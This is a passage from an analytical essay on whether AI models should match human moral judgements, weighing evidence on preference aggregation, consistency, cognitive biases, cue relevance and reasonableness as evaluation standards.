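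The ratings of social attraction are better evidence of real amplification. The gap between the attractive and unattractive employees was about 4.0 points for the models and 2.8 to 3.0 for people. Averaging cancels most random noise, and the gap between two average ratings equals the average of individual people's gaps, so comparing models with a crowd does not distort it. Inattention could shrink the human gap, but to account for the difference, about a quarter of the participants would have had to ignore the descriptions completely, and all of them had passed an attention check. The models may still give more extreme ratings without judging the employees to differ more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also drafted the original descriptions, and models may respond more strongly than people to cues written in a model's style.

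Models do not always respond to these cues more strongly than people do. The models Sauter and Schirmer tested responded less, on average, than people did to a family relationship, and in driving dilemmas most GPT-4o versions preferred saving the young much less strongly than people did. Swapping the gender of the employees had no detectable effect on people or models.

Researchers could test for amplification more directly by varying two cues at once. Suppose a person and a model choose between job applicants who differ in face and years of experience. In log-odds, a competent-looking face has a weight of 0.4 for the person and 2.0 for the model, and each year of experience has a weight of 0.2 for the person and 1.0 for the model. Between equally experienced applicants, the person picks the competent-looking one 60 per cent of the time and the model 88 per cent, which is close to the figures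 for people and GPT-4o. Yet for both, the face counts as much as two years of experience. Noise shrinks both weights by the same factor, so only a higher ratio of the face's weight to that of experience would show that the face has more influence on the model's choices, relative to experience. Lehr and colleagues showed their models only faces, so the models' choices provide only one of the two weights.

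## Which of these properties should a model share with people?

If a competent-looking face counted for as much in a model's hiring decisions as in people's, the model would be more like people, but the applicants would be no better off. Researchers still often use similarity to people as their standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. The idea behind many such comparisons is that a model is aligned, in the wider sense of acting on human values, if it decides as people do. That claim combines three premises:

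1. A model should have the preferences that people have.
2. Its decisions should hold together as well as people's do, and no better.
3. The cues that move people should move the model in the same direction and by the same amount.

Each premise needs its own defence.

### Whose preference?

Suppose 60 in 100 pharmacists would release the drug and 40 would follow the rule. A majority model always advises release. A distribution model advises release in 60 of 100 calls. A user-following model predicts what the pharmacist asking would favour and advises that.

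The majority model agrees with a randomly chosen pharmacist 60 per cent of the time. The distribution model agrees only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although it matches the human split exactly and would have the best cross-entropy. It also gives opposite advice at random to pharmacists with identical cases. Reproducing the split suits a simulated survey, but a single reply can do better by recommending release and explaining why four in ten pharmacists would keep the rule.

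If Anna wants a painting for her bedroom, a model should follow her taste, because nobody else has to look at the picture and most of the stable variation in people's ratings of abstract paintings is personal. A model that followed the majority would recommend the same landscape for every bedroom. But if the painting is for a library wall, all the visitors will see it, so Anna's taste shouldn't count for more than anyone else's. If 60 in 100 visitors prefer the landscape to an abstract canvas, the library could hang the landscape for six months in every ten and the abstract canvas for the other four. This would reflect the split without choosing at random.

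The pharmacist's case is more like the library wall than the bedroom, because the patient has to live with the result. A model that advised Ben to withhold the drug because he tends to do so would give his habits too much weight. Snoswell and colleagues propose that users and communities should be able to steer a model, but only within the range of views that reasonable people hold. Only 13 of the 69 papers tested whether models can be steered towards different moral views.

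Following the majority has another problem, which can arise even if every person is consistent. Suppose three members of a hospital committee answer these questions:

| | Is the harm serious? | Does serious harm justify breaking the rule? | Release the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that copied the majority on each question would answer that the harm is serious and that serious harm justifies breaking the rule, yet it would refuse to release the drug. Snoswell and colleagues cite this kind of result as a reason not to treat a population's combined judgements as the truth. A model may therefore have to depart from the majority on at least one question to be coherent.

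A model meant to follow a user's preferences has to decide which ones to follow when the user changes their mind. Keswani and colleagues ask whether it should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of these. If the user changed their mind after thinking about the case, the model should probably follow the later preference, but it should not if the user was just tired. The model cannot tell which happened from the user's choices alone.

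Developers' preferences matter too. *Governing AI through character*, a sociological analysis of Anthropic's public texts, argues that the company's judgements often enter through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. The paper uses "moral compression" to mean turning varied moral views and disagreements into a portable principle, score or ordered list. Even a developer who tells a model to follow the user decides which requests it should refuse.

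Sharing people's priorities is also not enough for a model to make good decisions. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers have focused on whether models reflect human moral priorities and neglected whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice. A model could put the patient's health first, as Anna does, and still release a drug that reacts badly with one the patient is already taking.

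### Do people want an adviser who agrees with them?

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people prefer advisers who share their decision, their reasons or both. They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain and measured their values with a questionnaire. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. One was a choice between going to a friend's birthday party (benevolence) and preparing for a presentation at work (achievement). The researchers treated the option that matched a participant's stronger value as that participant's decision.

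Each participant saw replies from three chatbots. For someone who valued benevolence more than achievement, the replies were:

- **Same decision and reasons:** go to the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- **Same decision only:** go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- **Same reasons only:** stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

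When participants chose which chatbot they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the one that shared only their decision 29 per cent of the time and the one that shared both 31 per cent of the time. The reasons-only chatbot's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about.

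Another possible explanation is that the researchers misidentified participants' decisions, which they inferred from the questionnaire. They acknowledge that people might have decided differently. Suppose many people who value benevolence would have stayed at home to work. The chatbot labelled "same reasons only" would then have shared both their decision and their reasons, the one labelled "same decision and reasons" would have shared only their reasons, and the third would have shared neither. This would produce the order that Park and colleagues found. The preference for the reasons-only chatbot also seemed stronger in the dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success, where participants mostly leaned towards concern for others. If they nevertheless liked the more self-interested option there, they would seem to like the chatbot that recommended it. Asking people for their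 own decision before showing them the replies would show whether this explanation is right.

Participants next chose among the chatbots for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what the chatbots would do. They could also choose no chatbot. Among those who chose one, no chatbot was reliably more popular than the others. Compared with the first part of the study, preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the chatbot that shared only participants' reasons towards the one that shared both.

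The participants declined every chatbot in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about drafting a message and 38 per cent about letting a chatbot act for them. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the 26-point difference is good evidence that people are warier of handing over a decision than of asking for advice. The drafting tasks were different, so that figure is harder to compare. People whose values differed more in strength also declined more often when consulting and drafting. All the tasks were hypothetical, so the study shows which advisers people said they would use, but not whether they would rely on the advice.

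### Should a model waver as people do?

People waver partly because they are tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should take account of changes of mind that come from reflection, but not these arbitrary ones. Ben probably wouldn't defend withholding the drug because the hour was late. A model that copied his wavering would also copy his unequal treatment of similar patients. Snoswell and colleagues add that other people can predict what a consistent decision-maker will do and guard against its mistakes. A model that avoids circular preferences is also safe from the money pump.

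Some wavering reflects the fact that the reasons on each side of a case are nearly balanced. A model can convey this without changing its answer. For example, it can recommend release every time while explaining that the case is close.

The main objection to a very consistent model is that it repeats its biases. Suppose that withholding the drug is wrong and that 1,000 pharmacists each face the case once. If each independently has a 20 per cent chance of deciding wrongly, about 200 patients go without the drug. If the pharmacists all follow one consistent model instead, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it learned in training to withhold the drug, the expected number is still 200, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000.

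A second opinion also helps less when it comes from the same consistent model. The majority of three independent pharmacists would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time, half as often as one pharmacist, while three calls to the consistent model would be wrong just as often as one call. Consistency may also mean that the same group loses every time. In the kidney study, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, so a heavier drinker would never have received a kidney in competition with a lighter one. People weigh the case differently, and some would have chosen the heavier drinker.

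But a repeated error is easier to find and correct. A hospital could discover the model's policy with a few dozen test cases and change it for everybody, whereas 200 scattered errors might reveal no pattern. Making the model less consistent would not remove its bias either. If it wrongly withheld the drug 80 per cent of the time instead of always, most patients would still go without, and nobody could predict which. The objection is therefore a good reason to test a model's policy before many people use it and to get second opinions from people or from independently developed models, since models with overlapping training data may share the same errors.

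Even when a question has no correct answer, a widely used model can do harm by reducing variety. If 1,000 libraries ask the same model which painting to hang, all of them may hang a landscape. Each choice would be defensible, but visitors would no longer see any abstract paintings. Models already draw on a narrower range of values than people do, so moral advice could lose variety in a similar way.

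### Why less bias does not make a better decision maker

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove cognitive biases from models at all. They distinguish these biases from social stereotypes, which they say there is broad agreement on reducing. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational reasoning. For example, most people prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate, although the two rates describe the same outcome.

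Dentella and colleagues doubt two assumptions behind the effort to remove such biases. The first is that the biases do people no good. They argue that a mental shortcut can break a rule of logic and still work well where people use it. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment positively or negatively depending on the alternatives, and the patient can use the description as a guide. The second assumption is that a model without biases would be neutral. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction will stay on course, but turning isn't neutral either, so a developer who corrects the bias has to decide which outcome is better. The usefulness of a bias also varies between cultures and situations, they add, so applying a single correction almost worldwide would spread one group's view of what a good decision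 is.

Their conclusion is right. A model could be free of every known bias and still give terrible advice. Their argument is also a good reason not to treat omission bias as a simple error, because a developer who removes that bias takes a side in a moral dispute.

Their argument is weaker when they apply it to the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues found. A developer does need a moral view to decide which of two opposite answers a model should give, but can see without one that equivalent questions should not get opposite answers.

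### Drawing a line between cues

People respond to faces and to the order in which answers are listed, so the third premise cannot be right as stated. A more plausible version is that models should share people's sensitivity to kinship, emotion and authorship but not to irrelevant cues. This version requires a way to tell relevant cues from irrelevant ones, preferably without first settling which moral or aesthetic theory is correct.

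To decide whether a change in answer order or labels should affect a judgment, it is enough to ask whether the case is still the same. That depends on what the text means, not on how much of it has changed. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of 30 moral scenarios that greatly altered their meaning. In one, a person cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him" in the new version. On a scale where negative ratings meant immoral, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. When a person closed an elevator door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, people's average rose from −2.36 to 1.22 and the model's only from −3.47 to −3.28. A model's ratings can therefore look stable because it has failed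 to detect a change in meaning.

Replacing a stranger with the pharmacist's daughter does change the case, but the test cannot settle whether kinship should count, because that is a moral question.

Haas and colleagues put this question at the centre of a roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the university where one of the authors works, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate answers, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The roadmap describes three obstacles to testing competence:

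- **The facsimile problem:** as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it is difficult to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The roadmap recommends new questions that models cannot have seen, such as one in which a father becomes his own half-brother through artificial insemination.
- **Moral multidimensionality:** many considerations interact, and some details are irrelevant. The remedy is to swap relevant and irrelevant details in and out of each question, and to vary its wording and format.
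- **Pluralism:** moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. No clever test solves this, so the roadmap suggests a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

One of its examples is that lying to a spouse is usually acceptable to keep a surprise party secret, but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. The day seems obviously irrelevant, even without a theory, because nearly all moral views agree that it is. For someone who keeps the Sabbath, though, the day may well decide whether working is acceptable. So the example still depends on moral views agreeing with each other.

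*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes testing whether a model still identifies the same features as morally relevant after changes that should not matter morally. This avoids using one model to grade another's moral competence before anyone has established that the grader is competent. But a researcher still has to decide which changes should not matter, so this test also depends on people agreeing about that.

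People agree less about whether kinship, emotion and authorship should matter, though a model's role often narrows the question. An adviser can consider a mother's duties to her daughter, but a system that allocates kidneys should ignore whether a patient is the surgeon's daughter. A recording of screams may be evidence that someone is in danger, but a louder recording of the same people may add no further evidence. In a competition for human-made paintings, an entry's eligibility depends on whether a person made it. If the competition is open to all paintings, judges need an aesthetic theory, or at least clear rules, to decide whether the maker should count.

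Even when a cue is relevant, its effect on people's choices does not establish how large that effect should be. In Contextual MoralChoice, a family relationship shifted people's choices by about 12 percentage points, but this gives no reason to think that a shift of 5 points would be too small or 20 too large.

### Asking for reasonableness instead

Copying people would also be a poor aim if models already reasoned better than most of them. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and suggests that doubters check by giving a capable model moral problems. Schröder and colleagues cite a study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist. But Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, told UAB Reporter that moral expertise takes more than plausible-sounding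 advice. Both the claim and the study rely on how good the answers seem to people, and the facsimile problem makes that unreliable.

Snoswell and colleagues propose evaluating models by whether they are reasonable, which is what people in a pluralistic society ask of one another. They describe a reasonable agent as one that reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. By this standard, a model in the pharmacist's place could either release the drug or follow the rule, as long as it could justify the decision and would decide the same way for a similar patient.

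Researchers have tested little of this. Of the 69 papers, 28 assess consistency and ten assess whether verdicts are reasonable. None examines whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict, which matters because reasons invented afterwards do not help anyone predict the next decision. Only one study required models to pick out the morally relevant facts from raw information. The rest supplied those facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model.

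Other proposals differ in how much they rely on a human standard. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the earlier paper uses ethicists' answers as the standard for scoring how well models identify, weigh and combine morally relevant features. The 2026 paper itself proposes structural conditions that a model should meet before anyone decides which moral views it should have.

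These proposals don't require agreement with a particular verdict, but they still require some moral judgement. Someone has to set the acceptable range and decide which cases are morally similar, which again raises the problem of deciding which cues are relevant. Testing only the structure of a model's reasoning would not exclude a model that consistently defended a cruel principle with well-organised arguments. The standard of reasonableness also fits taste less well. Anna doesn't need to justify liking the abstract canvas in her bedroom, though a judge who awards it a prize owes the other painters an explanation.

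### Four profiles and three uses

The claim that a model should decide as people do is most plausible when the model stands in for research participants. Such a model should reproduce people's disagreements, their wavering and even their response to answer order, or it will mislead researchers who study those things. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models cannot yet do this reliably. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's across 464 scenarios, but results like those for the mosquito show that a high correlation on familiar questions guarantees little about new ones. Schröder and colleagues also cite the argument that researchers would have to check any simulation against human data, and could then simply use that data instead. This argument is persuasive for a study's final results, but less so for trying out a questionnaire before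 giving it to people.

An adviser or a judge of creative work needs a different combination of properties, as the table shows.

| Profile | As an adviser | As a judge of creative work | As a stand-in for research participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preferences, different cues | Gives familiar advice in ordinary cases but may overlook a decisive new fact, such as damage that would heal | Picks popular works, perhaps for the wrong features, and may fail on unfamiliar styles | Can match survey averages but misleads in experiments that change a cue |
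| Different preferences, same cues | Can offer a useful second opinion if it states its starting point | Can compare versions of one work but predicts the public's favourites poorly | Can suggest which way a change will move people, but not how many hold a view |
| Same preferences and relevant cues, more consistent | Usually the best of the four, if it explains how people disagree and someone checks it for repeated errors | Treats entries alike, but several different judges are needed to preserve variety | Understates people's wavering and can make effects look too large relative to the spread of answers |
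| Same preferences, consistency and cues, including irrelevant ones | Repeats people's noise and prejudices | May favour an entry for its place in the list or its maker's name | The right profile, if the match also holds for new questions |
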